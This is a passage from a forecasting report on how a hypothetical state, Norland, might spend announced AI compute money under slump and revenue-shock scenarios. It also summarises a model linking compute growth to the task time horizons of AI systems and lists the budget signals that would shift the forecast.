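But a slump would also weaken the case for buying compute. Ministers who had presented compute as a source of growth would have to defend that claim while AI companies were failing. The finance ministry could argue for waiting, because prices might fall further. Private partners might withdraw, as NEC did from the K computer. A government that had promised to buy computing time, as the EU plans to do at its gigafactories, could end up paying more than the new market price. A sovereign fund that owned AI shares would have less money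 to spend when compute became cheaper.

States' responses would depend heavily on what caused the slump. If AI had disappointed its users, most states would probably lose interest. If AI kept improving but its backers had borrowed too much, states would have the same security and scientific reasons to buy compute, at a lower price. Even then, only states with cash and a project ready could move quickly. No earlier technology bust is a close precedent, because states were not buying AI compute on this scale. The 15 percent chance of expansion reflects Norland's lack of a sovereign fund, and a richer state might have twice that chance.

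Norland could spend less and still end up with as much hardware as it would have had without the slump, if equipment prices fell far enough. Expected payments on the uncontracted part fall by 33 percent in this scenario. If equipment accounts for 75 percent of the cost, its price would have to fall by 44 percent to make up the difference. That is a steep discount for new chips, though it may be realistic for used ones.

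### The combined forecast

Weighting the four scenarios by probability gives expected spending of about €831 million, or 55 percent of the announced €1.5 billion. Sorting the money by funding stage accounts for €595 million of the reduction, and the risk of a downturn accounts for only €74 million. A forecaster with limited time should therefore read Norland's contracts and budget documents before studying its growth prospects.

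The result changes when the main assumptions do.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternatives | Forecast, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of announced money paid by end of 2029 without a downturn | 40% | 20% or 60% | 690 or 971 |
| Chance of an AI slump | 20% | 40% or 10% | 790 or 851 |
| Chance of a revenue shock | 10% | 20% or 5% | 801 or 846 |
| Chance of cancellation in each downturn | 10%, 30% and 20% | 10 points higher or lower | 806 or 855 |

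In the middle rows, the extra probability comes from the case without a downturn. In the last row, it comes from the chance that the programme goes ahead as planned.

Actual spending may also be far from the €831 million average. If the €800 million that Norland has only announced is for one large site, the state will probably pay either most of it or very little. Total spending would then be more likely to be near €550 million or above €1.2 billion than close to the average. A reasonable 80 percent range might be €400 million to €1.3 billion.

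### From money to capacity

A forecast in euros is a poor guide to Norland's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

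The performance a euro buys grows more slowly than the capacity the world adds each year. Data from Pilz and colleagues imply that it grew about 1.3-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, and there seems to be no comparable figure for 2026. If Norland delays spending €500 million by a year, it gets 1.3 times the performance, but the world is by then adding 2.5 times as much capacity. Norland's share of the new capacity is therefore 52 percent (1.3 ÷ 2.5) of what it would have been without the delay. With a two-year delay, it is 27 percent (0.52 × 0.52).

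| Delay | Performance bought for €500 million | Share of new capacity kept, if additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Share kept, if they grow 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 52% | 87% |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 27% | 75% |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 14% | 65% |

To recover its original share after a two-year delay, Norland would have to spend about €1.85 billion instead of €500 million.

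An AI slump strengthens the case for waiting. If growth in new capacity slowed to 1.5-fold a year and equipment prices also fell by 30 percent, the same money, spent entirely on equipment two years later, would buy a share of the world's new capacity about 7 percent larger than it buys now. Norland therefore loses most by delaying when only Norland is in a downturn and the AI boom continues elsewhere.

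The result depends heavily on the growth rates used. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of each chip improved about 1.6-fold a year, but chips also became more expensive. Using 1.6 instead of 1.3 would raise the share that Norland keeps after two years from 27 to 41 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Using that rate would lower the share from 27 to 16 percent.

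### Compute and the length of tasks AI can do

If a downturn slowed the growth of compute worldwide, AI itself might improve more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The compute that developers used for research also grew at a steady rate over that period.

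The model has two parts. First, the time horizon depends on the compute used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

growth of time horizon = a × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The number a measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Second, algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need compute. New ideas become harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more experiments. In the long run:

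growth of algorithmic efficiency = b × growth of experimental compute

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = a × (1 + b) × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of about 0.454 for a and 0.95 for b, which makes a × (1 + b) about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon then grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles every seven months. If compute grows only twofold a year, the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold and doubles every 14 months.

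Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because language models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within these families. The relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest language models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

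OpenAI's own spending projections implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicted that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delays would be longer if returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest AI models.

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits the search for better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more hardware. It becomes less plausible as AI does more of the research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, in which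 halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they assumed that the number of researchers would keep growing at its past rate, so this version does not address the possibility of AI doing the research.

Even if the model is right, cuts to state budgets alone would have little effect on compute growth. If governments bought a tenth of the world's new compute and stopped completely, new capacity would be 10 percent lower. At 2.5-fold growth a year, companies would make up that loss in about six weeks, and growth would then continue at its old rate. By the same calculation, cancelling Norland's whole programme would cause a delay of a few hours. These estimates overstate the effect on leading AI systems, because most public machines serve scientists and small companies.

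A fall in private investment could matter far more, because it would change the growth rate itself. If the compute that AI developers use grew 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, growth in the time horizon would halve under this model. A downturn would therefore probably affect AI progress most through the companies' financing.

### Common errors

Forecasters make several common mistakes about state spending on compute. Most lead them to overestimate how much a government will spend or how much a downturn has changed its plans.

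- Adding announcements to contracts. For Norland, this gives €1.5 billion, about 80 percent more than the expected payment.
- Counting the same money twice when a government announces it again, as may have happened with Britain's £750 million.
- Looking at only one kind of budget. Japan's regular budget for AI and chips rose sharply in fiscal 2026, but total support fell.
- Treating payments during a recession as a response to it, although the government may have placed the orders years earlier.
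- Assuming that a shelved project is dead. A new budget or a change in debt rules can revive it, as in Edinburgh.
- Assuming that the state will buy more because chips are cheaper. Its revenue may have fallen by then, and its private partners may have left.

### Budget signs that should change the forecast

Signs of a change of plan usually appear in budget documents and company accounts before any computer is late. The table shows how much each sign would change the €831 million forecast if nothing else changes. The size of each adjustment is again a judgement.

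| Sign | Adjustment | Effect, € million |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry signs contracts for all the appropriated money | Count €400 million as contracted | +116 |
| The next budget funds half of the announced money | Count €400 million more as appropriated | +123 |
| The next budget leaves out the announced money | Lower the share paid from 40% to 10% | −211 |
| A revised estimate shows the ministry spending far less than its allocation | Lower the share of appropriated money paid from 75% to 50% | −88 |
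| Tax receipts fall faster than output and Norland's interest rates rise well above Germany's | Raise the chance of a revenue shock from 10% to 30% | −60 |
| Large technology companies cut their data-centre plans for two quarters in a row | Raise the chance of an AI slump from 20% to 60% | −82 |

The next budget is the most informative of these, because most of Norland's programme still depends on it. A move from supplementary to regular budgets should also raise the forecast for later years, even if the total stays the same. Authority to sign multi-year contracts is an even better sign, since it protected the K computer from another budget review.

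Capacity forecasts also need to account for whether the ministry has budgeted for electricity and staff from the month the chips arrive. If it hasn't, Norland may spend all the money on time and still leave the machine partly idle.
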